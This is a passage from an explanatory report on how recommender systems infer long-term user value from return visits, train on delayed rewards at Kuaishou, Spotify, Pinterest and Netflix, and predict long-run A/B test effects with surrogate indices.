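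The drop is so steep partly because of how Agarwal and colleagues generated the items. The items cluster around ten directions, one matching the user's utility vector and another largely matching her moreishness vector. A small change in the balance between the two can replace nearly the whole top ten. In a catalogue with many items between these two directions, the drop would probably be more gradual.

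The last experiment varied the share of items that matched the user's utility vector. Engagement ranking performed very badly when such items were scarce and improved as they became more common, while ranking by u₂ again reached the maximum. This suggests the method would matter most on platforms where valuable content is rare. But both comparisons assume that people return as the model describes and that engagement depends equally on impulse and value.

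### A million sessions from one person

The experiment on decay rates used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each, all from a single simulated user. A real user who opened an app 20 times a day would need 140 years to produce that many sessions, and her tastes would have to stay the same throughout.

A single sample of 1,000 sessions is more realistic, since the same person would produce it in 50 days. But errors in estimates of this kind usually shrink with the square root of the amount of data, so the errors from one sample would be roughly 32 times as large as those from 1,024 samples, and an error of 1% would become one of about 32%.

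Agarwal and colleagues suggest that a platform could pool data from users who behave very similarly, treat them as one "super user", and then refine the result for each person. A group of 1,024 people with 1,000 sessions each would supply as much data as the experiment. But it is hard to decide which users to group together. If the platform matches people by what they click and watch, it may group Marta with someone who watches the same accident clips and is glad of it afterwards. The two have different utility vectors, which the method is supposed to find, despite their similar engagement.

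Pooling can also make differences between people look like lasting value. If half of a group opens the app ten times a day and the other half once a week, anyone who has visited recently is probably a frequent visitor, and so is likely to keep visiting for days. If the platform fits one base rate to the whole group, this pattern will look like a slowly fading effect of the last session, which the method treats as utility. It would be safer to give each person a separate base rate and share only the taste vectors.

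### Addiction, routine and daily users

Agarwal and colleagues explicitly leave out long-term addiction, in which people may keep returning regardless of how their sessions went. In *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026) simulated users who can become addicted, each with a habitual system, a planning system and a parameter that sets the balance between them. When the recommender maximised engagement, users for whom most content was addictive mostly ended up addicted, while users for whom most content was not addictive gradually left the platform for healthier activities. The users who kept returning were therefore largely the ones the platform was harming. These results are as synthetic as those of Agarwal and colleagues, but they describe a plausible case in which the slow effect would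 be a misleading sign of value.

Ordinary routine causes trouble as well. In a Hawkes process, a visit raises the chance of another most strongly straight away. If Marta opens the app after dinner every day, her chance of returning is low for the rest of the night and peaks the next evening. Cai and colleagues found that retention at Kuaishou also differs between weekdays and weekends and shifts with events outside the app. Agarwal and colleagues propose a base rate that changes over time, which could absorb regular patterns like these. Changes to the recommender are harder to absorb because they follow no calendar, and Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system* states that the feed's models and signals "change frequently". (Habits that grow with use need a different kind of model, which a later section describes.)

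A platform with perfect estimates can still favour impulse, depending on what it maximises. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a platform could increase its daily users by making sessions so tempting that System 1 keeps bringing people back. For example, Marta would make 0.3/(1 − 0.65), or about 0.86, visits per unit of time if she saw only accident clips, and about 0.67 if she saw only gear lessons. A platform that maximised visits would therefore show her the clips.

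Maximising Marta's total utility over time also favours moreish content. Suppose a comic repair show has α₁ = 0.45 and α₂ = 0.35. It is slightly less useful per visit than the gear lessons, which have α₂ = 0.40, but it would bring Marta back 1.5 times per unit of time. Counting α₂ for each visit, her total utility would be about 0.53 per unit of time with the show and 0.27 with the lessons. Favouring the show may be sensible if it really is both fun and useful. However, the model has no outside option and φ is never negative, so every visit counts as a gain, even if Marta came on impulse and had something better to do.

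### Evidence from real platforms

Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they had not tested this model in practice, and no published study appears to have fitted it to real visit logs since 2024. They expect it to give better "directional" information than engagement does, even if its assumptions hold only approximately. They also cite earlier findings that utility correlates positively with long-term retention. But the method needs the slow part of each person's returns to track what that person values, which is a stronger condition than a correlation across users or services.

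Later papers have mostly cited the idea but used other methods. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, describe the return probability as a behavioural proxy for long-term satisfaction, but estimate value from people's choices and ratings. Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Recommender System as Slow and Fast Thinkers*, also borrow the language of two systems, but use "fast" and "slow" to mean how much computation a prediction receives.

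The closest work on real return visits comes from Facebook Reels. *Can Psychological Heuristics Enable Long Term Optimization* describes a system that identifies the most memorable moments of a session and uses them to predict retention. The peak–end rule, which holds that people remember an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its ending, worked best. This finding raises doubts about how Agarwal and colleagues summarise a session, because they use a plain average, which gives a forgettable clip as much weight as the best one. They mention weighted averages as a possible improvement. However, the Reels system is meant to predict whether people return, not to separate impulse from value in their reasons for returning.

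A system at YouTube Shorts tries to separate enjoyment from passive watching without using return visits. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that estimates three hidden quantities each time a person sees a video: how much they consume, how actively they respond, and whether the response is positive or negative. Another part of the model accounts for what the platform could have predicted from the video's length, the session and the user's general tendencies. In live tests, the system raised a main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67%.

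Chang and colleagues, like Agarwal and colleagues, could not tell from statistics alone which hidden quantity was which. They labelled the quantities using likes, dislikes and survey answers, which are known to be positive or negative. When they trained the model three times from scratch, videos that people liked and videos that drew explicit negative feedback were 1.7 to 2.0 standard deviations apart on the positive–negative scale. These signals are a more reliable basis for labelling than an assumption about how fast impulse fades, although Chang and colleagues point out that their "value" does not mean long-term value to the user.

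Platforms could test part of the return-visit model with their existing logs by checking whether two clearly different decay rates fit people's visits better than one. To find out whether the slower effect reflects value, they would also have to ask users about particular sessions some days later and compare the answers with the model's inferences.

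## How does a system learn from rewards that arrive days or weeks later?

Agarwal and colleagues use return visits to infer what a person values. Companies that train recommenders on slow signals usually take a simpler but still difficult approach. They treat the return itself as the reward, or they reward an earlier behaviour that tends to come before it.

Suppose Marta opens her video app on Monday evening, scrolls through 60 videos and comes back 14 hours later. The reward is late, because the system serves millions of other sessions before she returns. It is also rare, because 60 choices produce a single reward. And it is hard to credit to any one video, because Marta may have come back for the gear lesson, for the last clip she saw, or because she was stuck in a dentist's waiting room.

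Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2024), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, compare measuring the long-term effect of one recommendation to measuring what one unhealthy meal does to a person's lifetime health. At Spotify, they studied two ways of choosing a podcast to recommend that experiments had shown to have very different long-run results. A sample of 2.56 million recommendations was not enough to tell the two apart by users' total podcast listening in the 60 days after a single recommendation.

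### Kuaishou: shortening the time between visits

RLUR, the system that Cai and colleagues built for Kuaishou, uses reinforcement learning to minimise the time people spend away from the app. Each time a user's phone requests more videos, existing models predict eight reactions to every candidate, including watch time, likes, follows and comments. RLUR picks a weight between 0 and 4 for each prediction, and the app shows the six videos with the highest weighted sums. Engineers at other platforms set such weights by hand, but RLUR can change them for each user and request.

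The return time T is the gap between the last request of one session and the first request of the next. RLUR tries to minimise

T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

with γ = 0.95. The discount applies once per session and not once per request, which makes a large difference. If a session had 20 requests and each counted as a step, a return time five sessions ahead would keep only 0.6% of its weight (0.95¹⁰⁰). With one step per session it keeps 77% (0.95⁵).

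To handle the delay, Cai and colleagues train a second model, called a critic, to estimate the user's future time away, given the user's current situation and the chosen weights. After each request, training moves this estimate towards the critic's estimate at the next request. At the end of a session, the target is instead the actual return time plus the discounted estimate for later sessions. A long absence therefore raises the estimates for earlier requests, working back one request at a time, and RLUR learns to choose weights with low estimates.

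The system still learns slowly from return times alone, so Cai and colleagues add an immediate reward equal to the seconds of watch time plus the number of likes, follows, comments and shares. They justify this reward by its correlation with return. A further bonus for unfamiliar viewing histories encourages the system to explore. The live system gives the return-time and immediate rewards equal weights of 1, but their influence isn't equal. The return-time reward is capped at 3 while watch time is counted in seconds, so RLUR is partly a system for increasing watch time.

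Return times are also noisy, so RLUR compares each one with a prediction. Suppose 60% of all sessions lead to another visit within 20 hours, and a classifier gives Marta, a frequent visitor, a 75% chance of returning in that time. Multiplying the remaining 25% by 20 hours gives 5 hours, which is a lower bound on her expected return time. If she comes back after 10 hours, her score is 10/5 = 2. For an occasional visitor with a 20% chance, the bound is 16 hours, and the same 10-hour gap scores about 0.63. Lower scores are better, so the gap is a poor result for Marta and a good one for the other user. Dividing by the bound removes differences that the classifier can predict, but the ranking can still be wrongly credited when a surprising news story brings everyone back.

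Highly active users return quickly whatever they see, and they would dominate the training and bias it, so RLUR uses separate policies for highly active and less active users. The policy also keeps changing before the rewards arrive, so Cai and colleagues designed the training to give less weight to old data when the current policy would behave very differently from the one that produced the data.

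They first tested RLUR in a simulator built from a public dataset of Kuaishou logs. One baseline was the cross-entropy method, which tries many settings of the ranking weights and moves towards those that do best. Another was TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Method | Average days until return | Next-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy method | 2.036 | 58.7% |
| TD3 | 2.009 | 59.2% |
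| Return time only, next return only (γ = 0) | 2.001 | 59.6% |
| Return time only, later returns too (γ = 0.9) | 1.961 | 60.1% |
| Full RLUR | 1.892 | 61.8% |

In a live test against the cross-entropy method, RLUR eventually increased the number of times people opened the app by 0.450% and daily active users by 0.2%. Next-day retention rose by 0.053% and seven-day retention by 0.063%. Cai and colleagues say that on platforms of this size even a 0.01% change in retention is statistically significant. The gains took about 100 days to appear in full, with a sharp rise after day 80, so a two-week experiment would have missed most of them. The gain in next-day retention was dozens of times smaller than in the simulator. Because the test compared two complete systems, it doesn't separate the effect of rewarding return times from that of the watch-time reward.

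*PrefRec* (Xue, Cai and colleagues, 2023), a collaboration with Kuaishou, learns rewards from comparisons instead of a hand-written formula. A "teacher", who may be a person or a program, looks at two histories of use and picks the better one. A model then learns a reward for every step, so that the preferred history tends to have the larger total. If the totals are 3 and 2, the model gives the first history a 73% chance of being preferred. This spreads one overall judgement across many recommendations. The paper calls these judgements "human preferences", but they are the teacher's preferences, not the app user's. The teacher prefers histories in which the user visits more often and consumes more each time, on the assumption that such a user is satisfied.

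### Spotify: the habit formed with one podcast

Maystre and colleagues simplify the credit problem by narrowing the reward. When Spotify recommends a podcast, their system counts only the person's later listening to that podcast as the reward. They assume that recommendations help people in the long run mainly by starting habits with particular items, such as a weekly show or a playlist for commuting.

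Their long-run reward is the number of days on which someone listens to an item, added up over all items. Because it is a sum, they can value each recommendation separately:

value = [P(listen if recommended) − P(listen otherwise)] × [1 + V(after listening) − V(after not listening)]

P is the probability that the user listens to the item today. V, called stickiness, is the expected number of later days on which the user will listen to it. The first bracket is the effect of the recommendation on today's listening, and the second is the effect of today's listening on the user's habit of listening to the item.

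The subtractions matter most for items the user already knows. Suppose Marta has a 90% chance of playing her favourite podcast today if the app recommends it and an 88% chance if it doesn't. She will listen on about 40 later days if she plays it today and 39.5 if she skips it, so playing it today adds 1.5 days of listening, counting today. The recommendation is worth only 0.02 × 1.5 = 0.03 days, because she would probably have listened anyway.

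For podcasts that are new to the user, the formula becomes simpler. Few people would find a particular new show today without help, and Spotify confirmed this by withholding recommendations from some users, who were about ten times less likely to discover the selected show. The terms for not listening are therefore close to zero, which leaves

score = chance of a first listen × (1 + stickiness)

If Marta has a 10% chance of trying a gossip podcast and would return to it on one later day, she would listen on two days in total, so it scores 0.10 × 2 = 0.20. A cycling podcast that she has a 4% chance of trying, but would return to on nine later days, scores 0.04 × 10 = 0.40. A system that counted only first listens would recommend the gossip podcast because she is more likely to try it.

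An existing model predicted first listens. To estimate stickiness, Maystre and colleagues looked at people who had discovered a show anywhere in the app at least 60 days earlier, and counted the days each person came back to it. They fitted a linear model that predicts this count from a list of numbers describing the person's taste.

The first live test used a banner on Spotify's home screen that recommended one show to each user. Editors in twelve markets had picked between 3 and 74 eligible shows per market. For 63% of users, the policies under test did not all choose the same show. Among these users, the personalised long-term policy produced 81% more minutes of listening to the recommended show over 60 days, and 32% more days of listening, than a policy that maximised first listens. Fewer people tried the show under the long-term policy, but the median user who did listened for over 80%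 longer, so a few heavy listeners don't explain the result.

A larger test ran for nine weeks on a row of recommendations with tens of thousands of eligible shows. In the eighth week, users with the long-term ranking spent 1.7% more minutes listening to podcasts across the whole app. The number of people who made at least one "lasting discovery" in the first six weeks rose by 5.4%. A lasting discovery was a new show that someone listened to on at least three days and for at least two hours in total. The 81% figure is for one show after one recommendation, so the 1.7% is a better guide to the change in overall podcast listening.

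The method assumes that a show discovered through a recommendation is as sticky as one discovered in any other way. The banner test supports this, because actual listening closely matched the predictions. The method also assumes that recommending one show doesn't affect listening to anything else. Maystre and colleagues acknowledge that this is probably false, since a new podcast can replace an old one, or a bad suggestion can annoy people into closing the app. The rise in total podcast listening suggests that new shows didn't merely replace other podcasts, but they could still have replaced music or sleep.

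These assumptions let the method work with far less data. In the comparison of two policies described earlier, the estimate based on all podcast listening had a standard error more than 350 times that of the new method, so it would need about 120,000 times as much data (roughly 350 squared) to be as precise.

This system rewards recommendations that lead to a lasting habit with an item. Despite its long horizon, it does not try to keep people on Spotify, because its mathematical model gives each user a fixed chance of leaving that no recommendation can change.

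### Forming a belief before the reward is complete

Stickiness takes 60 days to observe, so Spotify's system at first had no stickiness data for new podcasts and gave them all the same default value. *Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) treats the choice among new shows as a bandit problem, in which a system repeatedly chooses between options of unknown quality and learns from each choice. Its algorithm updates an estimate of each show's stickiness every day, based on whether listeners come back.

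They learn from older shows how early listening relates to later listening. In their data, the median show brought people back on 3.4 of the 59 days after discovery, and half of all shows fell between 2.6 and 4.6. The full method tracks all 59 days at once, but a version with only the first week shows how it works. The new estimate of stickiness is

new estimate = old estimate + K × (observed first week − expected first week)

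K = C / (A + N/n)

where A is the variance of first-week averages between shows, C is the covariance between a show's first-week average and its 59-day total, N is the variance between individual listeners, and n is the number of listeners so far. K is large when the first week is a good guide to the total and when many people have listened. The variance of the belief also falls, by K × C.

This example of a new cycling podcast uses invented but plausible numbers: A = 0.09, C = 0.315, N = 2.25, and a variance of 2.2 in the total. Older shows averaged 1 return day in the first week, while the new show's listeners have averaged 1.5.

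| Listeners so far | K | Estimated stickiness (days) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.4 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 1.37 |
| 100 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 1.15 |
| Unlimited | 3.5 | 5.15 | 1.05 |

After a week and 100 listeners, the podcast already seems better at keeping listeners than three-quarters of shows. More listeners would reduce the uncertainty but can't eliminate it, because some shows keep their listeners at first and then lose them.

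To choose a show, the algorithm draws a random value from its probability distribution for each one and recommends the show with the highest draw. This technique, called Thompson sampling, tries out shows whose value is uncertain and stops recommending those that are clearly weak.

The approach depends on early listening being informative, as it was at Spotify. McDonald and colleagues estimate that with enough listeners, eight days of data explain half of the variation in stickiness between shows, and a month explains 95%. In their simulations with real listening records from 200 shows, the algorithm with daily updates did almost as well as one given all 60 days of results in advance. An algorithm that waited 60 days for complete results did badly until they arrived. Another, which chose shows by whether listeners came back the day after discovery, kept pace with the daily-update algorithm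 for about a month, then settled on a small set of mediocre shows and stopped improving. Next-day return was thus a poor proxy for a two-month habit, even though both measure return to the same podcast.

Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) prove an upper limit on expected regret in an extended paper also called *Impatient Bandits*. Regret is the shortfall compared with always recommending the best show. Early evidence multiplies the limit by e^(−I), where I is the information it provides about the long-run reward. In the example, the week of data from 100 listeners gives I ≈ 0.26 and lowers the limit by 23%, the same proportion by which the standard deviation fell. The theorem is more useful for this relationship than for the limit's actual values. With 200 shows, the limit in the example would still be about 53 days, although most shows differ by only a day or two.

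Zhang and colleagues also found that the algorithm needs good starting assumptions. When they replaced the assumptions it had learned from older shows with uninformative ones, it did about as badly as the algorithm that waited for complete results.

Spotify then ran a two-month test on hundreds of millions of users. The control group used the stickiness system of Maystre and colleagues, and the treatment group used the same system with daily updates. For recently released shows, each recommendation shown to a user led to nearly 30% more discoveries and over 50% more days of listening within 60 days. The number of recommendations for new shows hardly changed, so the gain came from choosing better ones. Across all shows, days of listening per recommendation rose by 7%, while discoveries fell slightly. The live system ranked shows by their estimated stickiness without the random draws, so the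 test supports the belief updates but did not evaluate the exploration strategy.

### Pinterest: rewarding what comes before a return

Pinterest lets people browse and save images, which it calls Pins. Its engineers looked for behaviour within a single day that predicts sustained use, so that they could reward that behaviour instead of waiting to see who kept using the site. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) started with users who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. They recorded what each person did on one "pivot day" and checked whether the person was then active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks, as about 4% were.

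The researchers built roughly 1,000 candidate signals from 174 basic measures of activity and trained a model to predict which users would become active. Given a random user who became active and a random user who didn't, the model ranked them correctly 65% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is enough to separate promising signals from weak ones, but it leaves most of a person's future use unexplained.

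Google researchers had used a similar screen in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*. Among people who visited equally often to begin with, they looked for behaviour that predicted more frequent visits five months later, and then rewarded it. (Using such surrogates to judge experiments is a different problem, which the next section takes up.)

The Pinterest team compared the volume of each behaviour with the user's own history. To control for exposure, they also divided the number of actions by the number of Pins the user saw, then subtracted the user's usual rate. Suppose Marta normally sees 100 Pins and clicks 10. On her pivot day she sees 400 and clicks 20. Her clicks have doubled, but her click rate has fallen from 10% to 5%.

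| Behaviour on the pivot day | Link with later activity, by volume | After controlling for exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring related Pins | Positive | Positive |
| Saving Pins | Positive | Positive |
| Deep engagement with varied topics | Positive | Positive |
| Light engagement with varied topics | Positive | Negative |
| Clicking on Pins | Positive | Negative |
| Using several parts of the app | Positive | Negative |

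Wang and colleagues conclude that the signals that change sign mostly capture broad, shallow browsing and can mislead. But people who are about to become regular users may browse a lot on the pivot day, and their click rates would then fall simply because they see so many Pins. In that case, the negative sign would be weak evidence that clicks are bad for anyone. The signals that stay positive are safer choices because they pass both tests.

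Wang and colleagues also found that after someone opened and saved a Pin from the home feed, the session continued for 7.80 more page views on average, compared with 4.45 for someone who was only on the home feed. They then split sessions at nine different lengths, from 2 to 38 minutes, and at every split the median wait until the next visit was shorter after the longer sessions. At the 20-minute split, the difference was about 2.7 hours. They summarise the pattern as a chain from deeper actions to longer sessions, faster return and higher retention.

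This evidence is observational, as they acknowledge. Keen users may both have long sessions and return quickly, in which case lengthening a user's session would not bring her back any sooner. Using session length to predict retention also reintroduces the measure that slow signals were meant to improve on. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, moreish content lengthens Marta's sessions while she gains less and less. A system that rewards long sessions because they predict return could favour such content.

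Pinterest uses three rewards that are more selective than raw session length. The first adds up the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow a recommendation in the same session, counting later ones less. The second penalizes "shallow closeups", in which someone opens a Pin and leaves almost at once without doing anything else. The third rewards engagement with a Pin unlike any of the user's established interests. None of them requires reinforcement learning. The ranking model predicts the first two as it would predict a click, and each prediction has its own weight in the score. For the third, engineers double the weight of the relevant training examples.

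At first, the penalty for shallow closeups applied to any closeup of less than a second, for all users. Overall results on the home feed improved, but over a longer period engagement and retention trended downwards among less active users. These users often went on to do something useful after closeups of just over half a second, so the system was penalizing Pins that had interested them. A second version set the threshold at half a second for less active users and one second for the rest, and retention trends were then positive in both groups. A proxy can therefore harm some users even while overall results improve.

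In the live tests, Pinterest counted a session as successful if it included at least one action such as a save, a search, a closeup or a click.

| Reward added to the home feed | Successful sessions, core users | Successful sessions, other users | Time spent, core users | Time spent, other users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper sessions | +0.24% | +0.48% | +0.09% | +0.10% |
| Penalty for shallow closeups | +0.16% | +0.16% | +0.46% | +0.24% |
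| New interests | +0.10% | +0.10% | +0.16% | +0.11% |

Weekly active users rose by about 0.1% with the reward for deeper sessions, and by 0.11% when Pinterest applied a similar reward to notifications. Both gains are small but were reported as statistically significant. "Successful sessions" are weaker evidence of long-run value, because a single click is enough for a session to count as one. People also hid or reported Pins less often with the revised penalty, which is one of the few results here that reflects users' opinions and not just further use.

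### Netflix: designing a proxy by hand

Netflix sells subscriptions, so retention means that a member keeps paying. In *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*, a post on the company's engineering blog, Pan, Tang and colleagues (2024) call retention their "north star" but consider it impractical to optimise alone. They want a reward that responds to individual recommendations, and renewal hardly does. A member decides whether to renew only once per billing period, after seeing hundreds of suggestions, and most members would renew whether or not any one suggestion was good.

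Their engineers instead write a proxy reward for each recommended title, based on what the member does with it. The reward might depend on whether she plays the title, finishes it and gives it a thumbs-up. Pan and colleagues consider clicks alone a reasonable starting point, but warn that optimising for them too hard favours clickbait. To improve the proxy, the team forms a hypothesis about what satisfies members, writes a new formula, trains a ranking on it and tests that ranking on real users.

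Even a proxy can arrive late, because a member may take weeks to finish a series. Netflix trains models to predict the missing feedback from what has happened so far. Suppose the reward is 0.2 for playing a series, 0.5 for finishing it and 0.3 for a thumbs-up. Three days after Marta starts a cycling documentary, the models predict a 60% chance that she will finish it and a 30% chance that she will give it a thumbs-up. The provisional reward is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.59. The system can learn from this figure immediately, and the prediction improves as she watches more. Like Spotify's daily updates, this method relies on early behaviour predicting later behaviour well.

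Pan and colleagues report that a model that predicts the proxy more accurately in offline tests often produces flat or even worse results with real members. They attribute this to a proxy that doesn't fully match long-term satisfaction, so a stronger model optimizes for the wrong goal more effectively. They adjust the proxy's formula until the live results improve. The blog post gives no figures for these experiments, and they still measure success by online metrics that the company believes reflect satisfaction.

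### What each reward would count as success

The rewards differ most when a person gets what she came for and leaves, or when she keeps coming back for something she regrets. The table applies each reward to two imaginary months in Marta's life.

| Main reward | She finishes a short gear course, fixes her bicycle and stays away | She returns every night to a gossip series she regrets |
|---|---|---|
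| Shorter time away (Kuaishou) | Failure | Success |
| Days spent with an item (Spotify) | Small success | Large success |
| Saves and other deep actions (Pinterest) | Success if she saves the lessons | Little reward unless she saves or downloads something |
| Playing, finishing and rating (Netflix) | Success, more so with a thumbs-up | Success if she finishes it, less so without a thumbs-up |

Kuaishou's reward gets both months wrong, and Spotify's makes a milder version of the same mistake. Pinterest's reward does better here because saving something usually means planning to use it later, though people can save gossip too. Netflix's example is the only one that includes Marta's stated opinion, and it helps only if she bothers to give one. (A later section examines what Meta gained by asking people whether they intend to return.)

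The choice of reward also affects which failures a company can notice. If Kuaishou's ranking brought Marta back every night for something she regretted, app opens would rise and the live test would look like a success. At Netflix, an engineer could at least notice the problem from a gap between finished series and thumbs-up ratings.

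## Do short experiments predict long-run effects?

Kuaishou's gains from rewarding quicker returns took about 100 days to appear in full, but few companies wait that long to judge a change. They run A/B tests, which randomly assign some users to a new version (the treatment group) and others to the current one (the control group). *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that platforms with over 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 tests a year, and that a typical test lasts between three days and three months. Companies usually want to know about slower outcomes, such as how many people will open the app each day in six months' time. They therefore have to predict a ranking's long-run effect from a few weeks of data, whether it learned from clicks or from delayed rewards.

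### The surrogate index

A surrogate is a short-run measure that researchers use to predict a long-run effect. In 2019 Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang proposed combining many such measures into a "surrogate index". The method has three steps:

1. Take users whose long-run outcome Y is already known, and fit a model μ(S, X) that predicts Y from their short-run measures S and their earlier characteristics X.
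2. Run the new experiment just long enough to observe S, and calculate μ(S, X) for every user in it.
3. Subtract the control group's average prediction from the treatment group's. The difference is the estimated long-run effect.

Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, but predicting the long-run effect requires three further assumptions, which *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out formally. The whole effect on the long-run outcome Y must pass through the short-run measures S, so that once S and X are known, knowing which version a user had doesn't change the forecast. No unmeasured factor may influence both S and Y. The relation between S and Y must also be the same in the new experiment as in the old data.

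A small example shows what can go wrong. A video app wants to predict how many days a month people will use it half a year from now, and its only short-run measure is minutes watched per day in the first week. Its past users fall into four groups of equal size:

| Free time | Minutes a day in week one | Active days in month six |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 15 | 6.5 |
| Little | 25 | 5.5 |
| Plenty | 55 | 14.5 |
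| Plenty | 65 | 13.5 |

The app has no record of anyone's free time. The line that best fits its data is

active days = 2.7 + 0.18 × minutes

Now the app tests a ranking with more accident clips, which adds 5 minutes a day to everyone's use. The surrogate index predicts a gain of about 0.9 active days per user. But among people with the same amount of free time, every 10 extra minutes is associated with one fewer active day. If the minutes cause that loss, the new ranking will reduce active days by half a day per user, so the index's prediction has the wrong sign.

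Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes the same pattern, in which short-term engagement rises but long-term retention falls. In the example, the whole effect occurs through minutes watched, and free time is the only cause of the error.

The other assumptions can fail too. The clips might damage Marta's trust in the app, which her viewing minutes don't measure. A participant in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues wrote up gave the example of a team that notices that activity on day 7 predicted activity on day 60 in past experiments, and starts sending a notification every seven days. The notification raises activity on day 7, but that activity no longer predicts activity on day 60. A ranking change also stays in place after the test ends, so measures from the first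 week can't capture the effect of what people will see in the twentieth.

Estimates of long-run effects have matched actual long-run results in some cases but not in others. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that, after the first month, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from estimates based on actual 18-month revenue. Sigerson and colleagues cite a case from the radio service Pandora, which varied the number of adverts for 21 months. Researchers tried many ways of estimating the long-run effect from ordinary usage data, but the estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

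### Two weeks against two months at Netflix

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, compared 14-day predictions with 63-day results at Netflix. Their data covered 1,098 test arms, each a variant of a personalisation algorithm. They used an "auto-surrogate", which predicts a metric from its own early values:

predicted 63-day average = β₀ + β₁Y₁ + β₂Y₂ + … + β₁₄Y₁₄

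where Yₜ is a member's value on day t. They estimated the weights β either from the same members' behaviour before the test or from a similar test.

The two-week predictions led to the same statistical conclusion as the 63-day results for about 95% of arms. Zhang and colleagues then supposed that Netflix would launch every arm with a significantly positive effect. Of the arms it would have launched using the predictions, 79% were significantly positive at 63 days (the precision) and none were significantly harmful. Those launches would have included 65% of the arms that were significantly positive at 63 days (the recall). For every 100 arms that the 63-day results supported launching, Netflix would therefore have launched 65, missed 35 and added about 17 that those results did not support.

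The 95% agreement rate is weak evidence of forecasting skill because most changes have no detectable effect. About 79% of arms were not significant at 63 days, so always predicting "no effect" would have matched the real results about 79% of the time. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. The 14-day predictions showed no significant effect in about 86.5% of arms, so they must have disagreed with the 63-day results on at least 7.5% of arms, which means agreement was at most 92.5%.

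The outcome is also an average over all 63 days, including the 14 days used to make the prediction. This overlap can hide a reversal. If a change raises the daily metric by 1 unit for two weeks and then lowers it by 0.2 units for seven weeks, the 63-day average still shows a gain of about 0.07 units.

Zhang and colleagues argue that Netflix can make up for the successes that short tests miss by running more tests. With 65% recall, it would need about 53% more tests to get the same total gain, and two-week tests would allow up to 300% more. The argument holds only if the extra ideas are as good as the first ones and their effects are additive.

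### What the platforms reported

*Evaluating for the Long Term*, published in August 2026, came out of a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. Their standard problem was to use seven days of engagement data to predict how a ranking change would affect the number of daily users six months later.

Most of them thought that effects rarely change sign, and that the literature exaggerates the problem because reversals make better stories. Some published evidence besides the Netflix study supports this view. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they could not find one experiment in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction, though this test would miss a misleading early rise that wasn't significant. At Pinterest, notification badges raised the number of daily users by 7% at first and still raised it by 2.5% in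 the long run.

Size is less stable than sign, especially for retention. On social media, according to participants, the effect of a ranking change on daily users has a "half-life" of around a month, by which they mean the time it takes to reach half its long-run size. They gave no data for this figure and did not specify the shape of the curve. If the effect closes the same fraction of the remaining gap every day, it develops like this:

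| Day of the test | Share of the long-run effect |
|---|---|
| 7 | 15% |
| 14 | 28% |
| 30 | 50% |
| 63 | 77% |
| 180 | 98% |

On these numbers, detecting the day 7 effect would take about 45 times as many users as detecting the full effect, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size.

### Why simple surrogates are hard to beat

Participants found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, which is the short-run effect on the metric of interest, multiplied by a conversion factor if necessary. For example, if the gap between the current effect and the long-run effect halves every month, a 0.1% rise in daily users on day 14 would suggest a long-run rise of about 0.36%.

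A simple surrogate works well partly because participants mostly judged surrogates by whether they led to the right launch decision. If an effect's sign seldom changes between the short and long run, a simple surrogate usually leads to the right one. An elaborate index can then improve only the few remaining decisions. It is also harder to explain, and when it changes, a team needs to know which behaviour caused the change. Its confidence intervals can also be too narrow, because they leave out errors from unmeasured causes such as free time.

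But this surrogate multiplies the short-run effect by a positive number, so it cannot predict a long-run effect with the opposite sign. It also works poorly for rare events, such as travel bookings, and for new products.

Participants preferred surrogates whose weights come from past long-run experiments, where random assignment removes the confounding. Few platforms have enough of these, since an index needs at least as many experiments as it has measures. Chance can also create a false link between short-run and long-run effects. If a treatment group happens to contain unusually keen users, both results look good even if the change being tested did nothing. One remedy is to split each experiment's users at random and estimate the short-run effect from one half and the long-run effect from the other.

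Sometimes a company can observe retention by the end of a test but finds it too noisy to use. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, writes that most of a subscription service's product changes affect retention so little that only very large experiments can detect the effect. Chou proposes a weighted average of the effect on a proxy and the effect on retention, with weights that depend on the size of the experiment. With the settings from Chou's simulations, and both effects measured relative to their typical size, the proxy gets about 73% of the weight when each group has 10,000 users, 20% with 100,000 and 2% with a million.

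### Four experiments that changed direction

Workshop participants said reversals are more common with pricing, aggressive attempts to make money from game players, and changes to content quality or relevance. The third area matters most for recommenders and includes the best-known cases.

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sends only relevant notifications | Time spent falls | Time spent is higher after a year |
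| Facebook removes quality terms from its ranking | Activity is higher after a month | Activity is lower after two years |
| YouTube demotes "trashy" videos | Watch time is 0.5% lower after three weeks | Watch time is higher after three months |
| Bing shows worse search results | Sessions per user rise for three days | Sessions per user are significantly lower after almost two weeks |

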